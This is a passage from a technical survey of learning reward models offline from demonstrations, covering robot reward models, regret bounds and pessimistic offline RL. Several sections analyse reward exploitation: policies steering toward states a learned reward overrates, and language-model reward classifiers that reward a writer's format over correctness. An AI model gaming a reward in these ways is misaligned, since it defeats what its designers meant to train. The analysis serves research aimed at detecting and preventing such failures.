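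The last row shows again that fitting the data is different from telling better attempts from worse ones. The full version gives the network the position of only the first frame. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the position of every frame, the network followed successful videos better but ranked attempts worse, probably because it could predict rising rewards by counting frames.

Another way to create a failed example is to keep the video and change the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe a successful video, and language models to propose instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". *RoboReward* also cuts some successful videos short, before the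 robot finishes. The reward model scores each video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Their training set also includes real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project where people test robot policies and rate the results. The effect of these human ratings isn't evidence about learning from demonstrations. To isolate the effect of the manufactured failures, Lee and colleagues removed them and measured the average error on instructions the model hadn't trained on.

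| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The manufactured failures greatly reduced the overall error but made no real difference on RoboArena. Most of the benchmark comes from Open X-Embodiment, where the failures were manufactured with the same two techniques, although people checked every label. The model therefore improved at recognising the kinds of failure it was trained on. For RoboArena, the training data already included real failures from the same type of robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether manufactured failures can replace real ones.

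Without the manufactured failures, every Open X-Embodiment video in training also had a score of 5. The network could learn to give a 5 to any video that looked like it came from that collection. TRAIL is designed to suppress this kind of source cue.

### Recorded failures

Real failures are hard to label with progress values, because a robot may pick up a block, drop it and pick it up again. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on comparisons as well as on progress. Its network takes two videos and predicts which one fulfils the instruction better, so a failed attempt can be paired with a successful attempt at the same task without frame-by-frame labels. Robometer also compares videos with rewound versions of themselves, and videos of the right task with videos of a different one.

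Its dataset has just over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Liang and colleagues tested the model in new scenes at three institutions. They measured ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The training data did not include the Trossen and SO-101 robots in the table. LIBERO-90 is a set of simulated tasks. For these tasks, they trained separate versions of the model on much smaller datasets.

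| Training | All new scenes | Trossen | SO-101 | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successes only | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons added, without recorded failures | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Recorded failures added | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

This is strong evidence that failures make a large reward model more discriminating, including on unfamiliar robots. In the new scenes, adding the recorded failures left the correlation with progress in successful videos almost unchanged, at about 0.94, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement. The result doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the 1,929 failures for LIBERO-90 more than doubled a training set of 1,709 demonstrations. Those failures were also artificial, since Liang and colleagues made them by replaying demonstrations with random noise added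 to the actions.

They also removed one type of comparison at a time from the full version. In the new scenes, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without the poor attempts, to 0.56 without the different-task pairs and to 0.48 without the rewound videos. Rewinding may have mattered more than recorded failures because any video can be rewound, while datasets that pair successes with failures supply only about 13 per cent of the recordings. Nearly three quarters of those recordings come from simulation.

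Robometer's gains from varied data also depended on its network and on how it compared videos. When Liang and colleagues trained it to score each video separately, as T-REX does, its ranking score in the new scenes was 0.33, about half of what it was when the network viewed both videos together. When they replaced the vision-language model with an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, the score fell to 0.01, even though the training set contained the same failures.

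### Failures that rewinding can't show

Tian and colleagues doubt that manufactured failures can substitute for real ones. They tested three reward models on real robot trials from RoboArena and measured how often each model ranked two trials in the same order as the human evaluators. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment. The second, GVL, uses a general vision-language model to estimate progress, and the third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model trained further on progress labels.

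The models matched human judgments on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52 to 62 per cent for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would match on 50 per cent.

Two examples suggest why. In one video, a robot lifts a lid towards the table but knocks it into a bowl the robot was told to avoid. In another, a robot pours nuts and some land outside the plate. The rewards kept rising in both cases because the robot was getting closer to the end of the task. Reversing or shortening a video of a careful lift or a clean pour can't add a toppled bowl or a spill, so rewinding can show progress being undone but not damage that is missing from the demonstrations.

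Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, without retraining it. Videos of real failures brought its rankings closer to human judgement and led to fewer serious cases of rewarding bad behaviour than written descriptions did. This supports training on real failures, but examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as training data.

### REDS and subtask segments

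In a long task, a single progress value can also make it hard to tell which part went wrong. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) introduced REDS, which divides each demonstration into subtasks, such as reaching a door handle and then pulling the door open. Each frame is labeled with the number of its current subtask, so the target reward rises in steps. People, simple programs or vision-language models can supply these labels.

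Training has three parts. The first brings the learned reward close to the stepped reward under a distance that ignores potential shaping and scale. The second gives later frames of a demonstration higher rewards than earlier ones, so the reward also rises within each subtask. The third matches each stretch of video to a written description of its subtask, so REDS can later identify the current subtask without labels.

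To get examples of failure for REDS, Kim and colleagues train an initial reward model on demonstrations alone, use it to train a policy, and add the policy's attempts to the training data. They label these attempts automatically. If the video stops resembling the description of the current subtask closely enough, REDS marks that subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the episode to it. A robot that drops a table leg therefore earns no credit for later movements that happen to look like screwing it in. In two simulated tasks, policies learned better from the reward model trained on these attempts than from the one trained without them.

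Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between several learned rewards and hand-written ones on four simulated tasks. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. REDS scored between 0.47 and 0.54, while ORIL scored between 0.70 and 0.71, so ORIL's reward was almost unrelated to the hand-written one. REDS had an advantage because only it had subtask labels, but the comparison shows that a plain discriminator reward may capture very little of a task with several steps.

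A REDS model trained on opening doors and on opening and closing drawers also worked for closing a door and a window. Policies trained with it did about as well as policies trained with a REDS model that had been trained on the new task itself. In another test, a reward model trained only on data from one type of robot arm was successfully used to train a policy for a different type.

### Which results are offline?

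Most of these reward models learn from fixed data, but researchers have usually tested them by letting a robot practise.

| System | Source of failures | Reward training | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Rewound videos, unrelated instructions | Offline | Offline, then online |
| RoboReward | Changed instructions, shortened videos, rated trials | Offline | Online |
| Robometer | Recorded failures, rewound videos, other tasks | Offline | Offline in one experiment, otherwise online |
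| REDS | Attempts by its own policies | Adds new attempts | Online, or offline then online |

An hour of online practice with ReWiND raised a two-armed robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent, although a person also signalled each success. Online practice with RoboReward raised another robot's success rate at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person supplied the rewards. But online practice can expose actions that the reward model overrates, which offline RL can't do.

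Robometer's offline experiment mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations on the SO-101 robot. Averaged over two tasks, its rewards gave 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, which was either RoboReward or a reward for success alone. All the policies learned from the same recordings, so the difference came from the rewards. However, the reward models had trained on different data in different ways, so the gain can't be attributed to varied failures in the training data. Liang and colleagues also reported results for the best version of each policy from its whole training run, and finding that version requires running the robot.

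In a furniture-assembly experiment, the REDS reward gave almost no advantage until the robot could practise online. After offline RL on 300 expert demonstrations, the policy trained with REDS completed an average of 1.10 subtasks, compared with 1.10 and 1.05 for policies trained with two rival rewards. After 150 episodes of online practice, the REDS policy averaged 2.45 subtasks, while the other two averaged 1.25 and 1.10.

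### Written answers as demonstrations

Language models can also learn from demonstrations. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, using people's written answers to questions as the demonstrations. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

Learning a reward for language is easier in one respect than learning one for a robot. Choosing a word adds it to the text, so the result of every alternative is known, including those no writer chose. Offline IRL for a robot often lacks this information, as with the block that nobody threw. Conversation data lack it too, because they don't show how the user would have replied to a different answer.

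Training a language model to predict the written answers word by word is behaviour cloning. To learn a reward instead, developers can have the model answer the same questions and train a discriminator to tell the written answers from the generated ones. Good generated answers are then false negatives, because the discriminator is trained to treat all generated answers as negatives. Training stays offline if the generated answers are a fixed batch, but it becomes more like GAIL if developers replace them as the model improves. Generating new text is much cheaper and safer than running a robot, though.

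The main risk is that the classifier learns to recognise the writer. Suppose 90 per cent of written answers are correct and 80 per cent are in plain paragraphs, while 60 per cent of generated answers are correct and 90 per cent are bulleted lists. If format and correctness are unrelated within each group, the ideal classifier gives the rewards in the middle column of the table.

| Answer | Reward when formats differ | Reward when formats match |
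|---|---|---|
| Correct, in paragraphs | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, in paragraphs | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Correct, in a list | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, in a list | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A wrong answer in paragraphs gets a far higher reward than a correct one in a list. A policy trained on this reward would gain more by changing its format than by correcting its mistakes. If 80 per cent of the generated answers are also in paragraphs, the reward depends only on correctness (right-hand column).

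Developers therefore need good and bad answers that share a style. They could introduce errors into the written answers, such as a wrong date or a missing step, or pair a written answer with a different question. These changes resemble robot techniques such as rewinding a video, which keeps the same camera, room and robot. Robometer similarly draws half of its different-task pairs from within a single dataset so that the network can't rely on each dataset's appearance. Each technique has its own gap, however. For example, pairing answers with the wrong questions trains the classifier to judge relevance, but not whether a relevant answer is true.

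Another option is to compare the language model's answers before and after it learns to imitate the demonstrations. Both sets come from the same model, which removes some differences between sources. But imitation changes the model's style as well as its accuracy, so the classifier may still reward the demonstration writer's style.

Many language reward models learn from people's choices between two answers rather than from demonstrations. Those choices directly show which answer someone prefers, while demonstrations don't include judgments of the model's own answers. Good results with preference data therefore don't show that a reward learned from demonstrations would work as well.

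Comparisons are sometimes easier to get for reasoning problems. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can use that answer instead of demonstrations to label the model's own attempts right or wrong, and both groups will be in the model's style. Worked solutions by people could still help with the intermediate steps, which the program doesn't check, but a classifier trained on them might reward numbered lines and tidy notation whether or not the steps are valid.

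## What happens to the policy when a learned reward replaces the true one?

An error in the reward model does harm only if it lowers the policy's true return, and this loss is usually measured as regret. ORIL's policies achieved lower returns than policies trained on the true reward from the same recordings, but that difference doesn't show which reward errors caused it. A short derivation shows which errors can lower true return.

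### From reward error to regret

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, π* the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that training on r̂ produces. J(π, r) is the expected return of a policy under a reward. Adding and subtracting both policies' returns under the learned reward splits the regret into three parts:

J(π*, r) − J(π̂, r) = [J(π*, r) − J(π*, r̂)] + [J(π*, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)] + [J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r)]

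The first bracket is how much the reward model undervalues the best policy, and the last is how much it overvalues the learned policy. The middle bracket is the optimisation error. If training finds the best policy for r̂, this bracket can't be positive, because no other policy earns more under r̂.

A policy's return equals its average reward over its visitation distribution, divided by 1 − γ. The first bracket is therefore the average of r − r̂ over the best policy's visits, divided by 1 − γ. The last is the average of r̂ − r over the learned policy's visits, divided by the same number. Replacing both differences with their absolute sizes gives the basic bound:

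regret ≤ (E_π*|r − r̂| + E_π̂|r − r̂|)/(1 − γ) + optimisation error

A designer can at best estimate the reward model's error on recorded data, but the best policy and the learned policy may both visit different state-action pairs from those in the data. If a policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the data contain it, where C is the policy's concentrability coefficient, then the reward model's average error over that policy's visits is at most C times its average error on the data, ε. Without optimisation error, the regret is therefore at most (C* + Ĉ)ε/(1 − γ), where C* is the coefficient for the best policy and Ĉ the coefficient for the learned one.

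Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so returns range from 0 to 100. If the average error on the data is 0.01 and both coefficients are 2, the bound allows a loss of 4. If both coefficients are 20, it allows a loss of 40 for the same error.

The three block-stacking datasets from the start show the effect of coverage. Suppose the expert's policy is best, but training on the learned reward produces the variant that rotates the block first. With an average error of 0.01, the bound limits the loss to 8 for the broad dataset and 9.6 for the half-and-half one. It sets no limit for the narrow dataset, because that dataset has no record of the rotation.

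These bounds describe the worst case. To reach them, the errors would have to fall on the pairs that each policy visits most often relative to the data, and lower the best policy's reward while raising the learned policy's. Errors that affect both policies equally cancel out. For example, if the model adds 0.5 to every reward, the bound allows a regret of 100 even when both coefficients are 1, but the actual regret is zero because the ranking of policies doesn't change. Potential shaping also cancels out.

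### Low training error and high regret

A reward model with a very small average error can still lead to a very poor policy. Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 per step, and 0.1 per cent of the recorded steps show the arm holding a crushed block, which has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives a crushed block a reward of 1 and is exact everywhere else, so its average error over the recorded steps is 0.001. A policy that crushes the first block and holds on to it earns nearly 1 per step under the learned reward but almost nothing under the true one, so it loses almost all of the best policy's return of 80.

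The designer could rule out this failure from the average error alone only if that average were below 0.0008, which would guarantee an error below 0.8 on a crushed block. If crushed blocks made up 10 per cent of the recorded steps, an average below 0.08 would be enough. A low average error is therefore stronger evidence of a good policy when the recordings are varied, even if the variety doesn't make the model more accurate.

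Optimisation makes such failures more likely because it favours behaviour whose reward the model overestimates, just as it does with noisy value estimates. Suppose the demonstrators' grip earns 0.7 and the model scores it correctly. All other grips earn 0.5, and the model's errors on them are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. With ten other grips, there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least one scores above 0.7. With 1,000, this is almost certain, and the highest score among them averages about 0.82. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but optimisation is more likely to find a large error when there are more grips to choose from.

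Reward models that work well offline can fail badly when nothing keeps the policy near the data. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies online using rewards learned from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. On the Walker2D robot, training with a standard reward network learned from recordings of medium and expert behaviour gave a true return of −6, compared with 1,927 when training with the true reward. Offline, the same kind of network, trained on the same dataset, produced policies that scored 109 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and expert behaviour scores 100.

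Another possible cause, besides exploitation, is that the reward model may have given an untrained robot no useful guidance to begin with, because such a robot falls over in ways that neither a medium nor an expert policy does. More varied recordings did not consistently help with this. Pang and colleagues also used "medium-replay" data, which an agent records throughout its training up to a medium standard. With the standard network, these data gave the highest of the three returns on Walker2D, at 352, and the lowest on Hopper, at 241.

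### What pessimism can and can't limit

Pessimism keeps the learned policy near the data, which lowers Ĉ and so limits the second error term in the bound. It can't lower C*, because the best policy's visits don't depend on training. For example, if rotating the block first is better, the narrow block-stacking dataset contains no evidence of this from which to train the reward model, and a pessimistic policy won't rotate first. Staying near the data can also add to the optimisation error, since the policy may have to give up behaviour with a higher learned reward.

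Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the reward itself, which they learn from preferences between pairs of trajectories. They keep every reward function that explains the preferences almost as well as the best-fitting one, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across that set. They measure returns relative to a reference, such as the recorded behaviour, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

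A policy's guaranteed return is its return under the reward in the set that is least favourable to it. If the set contains the true reward, the chosen policy's true return is at least its guaranteed return, which is at least the best policy's guaranteed return because the method picks the policy with the highest one. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true and guaranteed returns, and quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. The bound no longer depends on what the learned policy visits, but the data must still cover the best policy well enough to narrow the range of rewards it might earn. If they don't, the method can still compete with any policy that the data do cover.

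This policy is generally too hard to calculate exactly, so practical methods use simpler restrictions. For example, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) restricts the policy to actions in the data.

Most offline RL penalties depend on how often an action appears in the policy's dataset, but the reward model's training data may contain much more or less evidence about that action. Suppose the policy's dataset contains 10,000 unlabelled throws, but the reward model was trained on a few demonstrations that included none. The penalty for rarity is close to zero, even though the learned reward for throwing is little more than a guess. Adding varied recordings only to the policy's data can therefore weaken the penalty's protection, because more actions count as well supported while their reward labels become no more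 reliable.

### Building caution into the reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, make the reward model itself conservative. They combine expert recordings with lower-quality ones, which they call diverse data, and train a simulator on both. Their algorithm then alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy inside the simulator. Each reward update lowers the loss

Z E_π̂[r̂] − E_E[r̂] − E_D[β r̂] + Z ψ(r̂)

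where E_π̂ is an average over the policy's simulated visits, E_E an average over expert records and E_D an average over all records. The first term pushes the reward down wherever the policy goes in the simulator, and the second pushes it up on expert records. If the policy drifts towards an overrated state, the next update lowers that state's reward, which directly counters the selection effect. The weight β(s, a) adjusts the reward of each record separately, Z is 1 plus the average weight, and ψ penalises large rewards.

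CLARE gives a positive weight to any record where the simulator is accurate, whoever produced it. Expert records where the simulator is inaccurate get a negative weight that cancels their effect, and the remaining records get zero. The choice comes from a bound on the gap between the expert and any policy π, measured in average reward per step with rewards between −1 and 1:

gap ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) × simulator error + 2D(π, expert records) + 2D(expert records, expert)

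Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The simulator error is this distance between the distributions of true and simulated next states, averaged over the policy's visits. With γ = 0.99, the simulator error is multiplied by 198, so an average error of 1 per cent adds 1.98 to the bound. Since the gap can't exceed 2 anyway, the bound is more useful for guiding the algorithm's design than for predicting its returns.

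The learned reward doesn't appear in this bound. According to the bound, a policy does well if it behaves like the expert and stays where the simulator is accurate, and the weights adjust the learned reward to balance these two aims. A low reward in CLARE can therefore mean that the behaviour is unlike the expert's or that the simulator is unreliable there. This helps protect the policy, but it makes the reward harder to use for judging behaviour.

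Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on datasets of 10,000 steps. The table shows true returns.

| Robot | Half expert, half random | Half expert, half medium | All expert | Expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2,874 | 3,613 | 4,991 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 | 10,749 |

Replacing half of the expert data with random recordings lowered the return considerably on every robot, while replacing it with medium recordings lowered it only slightly on Ant and HalfCheetah. Both replacements also halved the amount of expert data, so these results don't show the effect of adding diverse data to a fixed set of demonstrations.

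Another comparison suggests that pessimism in policy learning isn't enough by itself. Yue and colleagues combined ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with policy updates from COMBO, the pessimistic algorithm that CAMERON also uses. Using expert recordings alone, this combination scored 23 on Walker2D, compared with CLARE's 4,991. However, CLARE's level of caution is adjustable, and the best setting varied between tasks. Choosing it by true return would require running the policy.

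Yue and colleagues trained policies online with CLARE's learned reward and with the true reward. The learned reward guided training well and led to more stable performance than the true one, which they attribute to the learned reward's built-in caution. This test shows that the learned reward is useful, but it doesn't measure how much performance offline RL loses when a learned reward replaces the true one.

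### Keeping caution outside the reward

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty for uncertainty separate from the reward. They look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. Inside a learned simulator, that policy maximises r̂ + U plus an entropy bonus, where r̂ is the learned reward and U is a penalty. U becomes more negative as the simulator's uncertainty grows. Each round improves the policy slightly, then raises the reward along an expert trajectory and lowers it along a simulated trajectory from the current policy.

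This separation makes it easier to use the reward with another dataset, for which a simulator may be reliable in different places. The separation is incomplete, because if the expert often enters a state with a penalty of 1, the learned reward there may have to be up to 1 higher to explain why the expert goes there.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the data need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits, and that the number of records required grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss in log-likelihood. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, their algorithm can also find a solution within that loss. But the guarantee is about how closely the resulting policy matches the expert's action probabilities in states the expert visits. Behaviour cloning has the same aim, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the reward would rank other behaviour correctly.

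Zeng and colleagues kept the expert demonstrations the same and varied the recordings used to train the simulator. The table shows the policy's return as a share of the expert's.

| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| Hopper | 70% | 87% | 95% |
| Walker2D | 74% | 74% | 78% |

Medium-replay data are more varied than recordings of one medium policy, and they helped on two of the three robots. The mixture of medium and expert data did best on all three, as the theory would suggest, since it covers the expert's states most fully.

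The simulator affects both the reward and the policy, so the table can't show which of them improved. Another experiment helps separate them. Zeng and colleagues used the reward they had learned with medium and expert data to label the medium-replay recordings, then ran offline RL on them. The policies did about as well as when the reward had also come from medium-replay data. If better coverage had produced a much better reward model, these policies should have improved. The gains in the table therefore probably come more from policy learning than from the reward.

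CLARE matched this method on Hopper but earned less than 7 per cent of the expert's return on HalfCheetah with every dataset. Zeng and colleagues explain that when diverse data greatly outnumber the demonstrations, CLARE imitates the whole mixture instead of the expert. This can happen because of how CLARE weights the records. Suppose a dataset of one million records includes 5,000 from the expert, and the simulator is accurate for half of the records from each source. CLARE drops the inaccurate half of the expert's records from its target and spreads their weight evenly over all 500,000 accurate records. Nearly all of these come from other policies, so about half of the target behaviour no longer comes from the expert.

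The main results for both methods compare the learned policy with the expert, so the gaps include the difficulty of learning any good policy from the recorded data. Comparing the learned policy with one trained offline on the true reward would isolate the effect of the learned reward. Even then, a small gap might not show that the learned reward is accurate, because *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, 2023) found that a trivial reward already gives good policies on many offline RL benchmarks.

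### Errors in step-wise rewards

Many reward models learn from judgements of whole trajectories but must then score individual steps. T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations, and preference-based methods learn from pairwise comparisons. A model can rank every recorded trajectory correctly and still score individual steps so badly that the policy learns the wrong actions.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six states. Each episode starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4 and ends in 5 or 6.

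| Path | In the data? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4–5 | Yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1–3–5 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2–4–6 | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1–4–6 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 1–4–5 | No | 3 | 4.5 |

The reward model ranks all four recorded paths correctly. But it overrates the step from 1 to 4 by 0.5 and the step from 4 to 5 by 1, and these errors add up on the unrecorded path 1–4–5. Starting from state 1, offline RL stitches the two steps together and chooses this path over 1–3–5, which lowers the true return by 1. Both steps are in the data, so a penalty on rare actions wouldn't prevent the mistake.

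Varied data create many opportunities to combine parts of different episodes. If ten episodes pass through the same state, their first and second parts can combine into 100 paths, only ten of which are in the data. Each new path might be an improvement, but it also adds a chance that errors in the learned reward will make a poor path look best.

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits stitching early in training. It first learns to predict the actions in recorded episodes from the returns that followed them, then gradually gives more influence to a value function that can stitch. With human preference labels on nine robot datasets, DTR averaged 82.9 on the scale from random to expert behaviour, compared with 73.3 for the standard offline algorithm IQL. Predicting actions from returns alone, which avoids stitching altogether, averaged 67.5. Keeping the value function's influence constant lowered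 DTR's average by about 3 points.

In the six-state example, enough comparisons could correct the error. If people choose the better path more consistently when the gap in returns is larger, the size of the gap can be estimated from their choices, and the unrecorded path's return can be calculated from those of three recorded paths (2 + 4.5 − 3.5 = 3). Zhan and colleagues prove that in other cases no number of comparisons is enough, even when the data cover every step the best policy takes.

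Suppose every recorded episode combines a careful grip with a fast placement, or a fast grip with a careful placement, and people like the two combinations equally. Careful steps might be worth 1 and fast ones 0, or the reverse, and both rewards fit the comparisons perfectly. An episode that is careful throughout would earn 2 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Each action makes up half of the records for its step, so the concentrability coefficient for single steps is only 2, but the dataset lacks variety in how actions combine. Comparing a few episodes that are careful throughout with the existing ones would show which reward is correct.

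Zhan and colleagues use a coefficient for whole trajectories, which can be far larger than one for single steps. In a task with ten steps, a single-step coefficient of 2 can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for trajectories. Shorter segments reduce this problem if the labels describe the segments, but T-REX's labels don't always do so.

The type of reward model also matters. Pang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, to score state-action pairs directly. They train it to reconstruct pairs from preferred trajectories well and pairs from rejected trajectories badly, and a pair's reward depends on how well the network reconstructs it. A refined version, C-DPR, compares how well the network reconstructs a pair when told it comes from a preferred trajectory with how well it does when told the pair comes from a rejected one.

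Across nine robot datasets, replacing a standard reward network with C-DPR, a diffusion-based reward model, raised the average score from 45.9 to 81.1 with the offline algorithm TD3BC, but only from 72.7 to 79.3 with IQL. The recordings and preference labels were the same, so the gains came from the reward model, and their size depended on how sensitive the policy algorithm was to reward errors. On some Hopper datasets, diffusion-based rewards led to better policies than the true reward did.

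Adding preference data made less difference beyond a moderate amount. With IQL and the simpler version of the diffusion reward, the average was 64.8 with two pairs of trajectories, 76.9 with 50 and 78.8 with 2,000. Pang and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels can mislead the model, so more comparisons don't necessarily help.

### Selecting good data instead

If reward errors are hard to control, it might be better to pick out the good behaviour and imitate it without a reward model. Yue, who also led the work on CLARE, and colleagues argue for this in their 2024 paper on diverse demonstrations. They object that offline reward learning typically depends on a learned simulator and on unstable adversarial training between the reward and the policy, which is sensitive to its settings and hard to apply to complex tasks.

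The ILID method selects recorded actions by the states they lead to. It trains a classifier to recognise states like those in the expert demonstrations. Whenever an imperfect recording reaches such a state, ILID selects the last few actions before it, even if no expert took them. It then trains a policy to imitate the expert data and the selected actions, with weights that limit interference from poor selections. For example, if a clumsy operator knocks a block sideways and then brings it back to a position the expert also reached, ILID can learn the recovery.

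The theory behind ILID explains why such recoveries help. Cloning's worst-case loss grows with episode length, because one unfamiliar state can lead to a long series of mistakes. With enough recordings that lead back to expert states, Yue and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't grow with episode length in this way, provided the expert earns similar returns from different starting points. Their proof assumes that each action has a predictable result and that the expert is optimal. In their experiments, ILID beat the existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically performing two to five times as well.

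This is strong evidence that diverse data can improve a policy without improving a reward model. But ILID still has to learn which states are good. Its classifier compares expert states with the mixed data, much as ORIL's does, so it can pick up the same irrelevant cues.

If ILID wrongly accepts a state, however, its policy clones a few unhelpful actions, whereas a policy trained on a reward model with the same error may learn to steer towards that state. Unlike a reward model, though, ILID can't rank selected recoveries that all lead back to expert states. It also can't identify behaviour that surpasses the expert's, and a discriminator reward is little better at this because it too measures resemblance to the expert. The case for a reward model is therefore strongest when it has learned from graded behaviour, as in T-REX, and can rank attempts that are better than any demonstration.

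## Why can offline RL succeed with a wrong reward?

Most of the experiments so far evaluate a reward model by the policy that learns from it. This works only if bad reward models lead to bad policies. In offline RL they often don't, because the choice of recordings and the algorithm's pessimism can produce good behaviour almost regardless of the rewards.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards. In simulated robot datasets from D4RL, a widely used offline RL benchmark, they replaced the recorded rewards with zero on every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. The table shows the results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

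| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

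On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. With negated rewards, the robot stayed upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 with the true reward and 457 in the recordings, even though the negated reward penalises every step the robot stays standing. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, however, every wrong reward did worse than cloning.

Some of this robustness comes from how Li and colleagues ran the experiment. They deleted the steps on which Hopper or Walker2D fell, but only in the data with wrong rewards. With the true reward, the same deletion raised ATAC's score only from 84.8 to 88.1 on the medium Hopper data, but from 5.6 to 18.8 on recordings of a random Hopper policy. The second increase accounts for most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards on the random data, where ATAC scored 22.6 with them. Li and colleagues also chose the degree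 of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward by running the policies and comparing their true scores, which a designer who lacks the true reward can't do.

Success with a wrong reward also depends on the algorithm. CQL, another popular pessimistic method, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker2D data with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero rewards.

### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues call their explanation the survival instinct. Because of pessimism, a policy gets a high estimated value if it can stay among recorded states and actions for a long time. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

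maximise J(π, r̃), subject to π staying on-support

Here r̃ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct. The proof considers every reward function that agrees with r̃ on the recorded state-action pairs. A pessimistic algorithm has low regret under all of these functions, including one that heavily penalizes every unrecorded pair. A policy can have low regret under that function only if it almost never visits those pairs.

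Whether staying in the data is good behaviour depends on what people recorded. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if, for every wrong reward under consideration, every policy that solves the constrained problem earns close to the best true return. If the data cover the best policy, offline RL can succeed when either the reward is right or the data have this bias. Finding a policy that stays in the data may be hard in practice, and the theory does not account for this difficulty.

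A ten-step version of the block-stacking task shows how the bias arises. In some recordings, the arm finishes the stack in four steps and the stack stands for the other six. In others, the arm drops the block on the fourth step and the operator stops recording. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the stack stands. The algorithm gives every step missing from a recording a reward of −2, lower than any reward in the data. The table gives the resulting totals, including those for an arm that does nothing for ten steps.

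| Reward in the data | Finished stack | Dropped block | Idle arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | −12 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Random (on average) | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| Negated | −6 | −12 | 0 |

If the data contain only finished stacks and dropped blocks, the algorithm chooses the finished stack under all four rewards. Cloning would copy both kinds of episode, including the movements that lead to a drop. But the algorithm has to be pessimistic enough. With a penalty of only 0.5 per missing step, the dropped block would total −3 under the negated reward and score higher than the finished stack.

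Adding recordings of the idle arm removes this protection. The idle arm also survives for ten steps, so training with zero or random rewards no longer favours the finished stack, and training with the negated reward favours idleness. Only the true reward still leads to the right behaviour.

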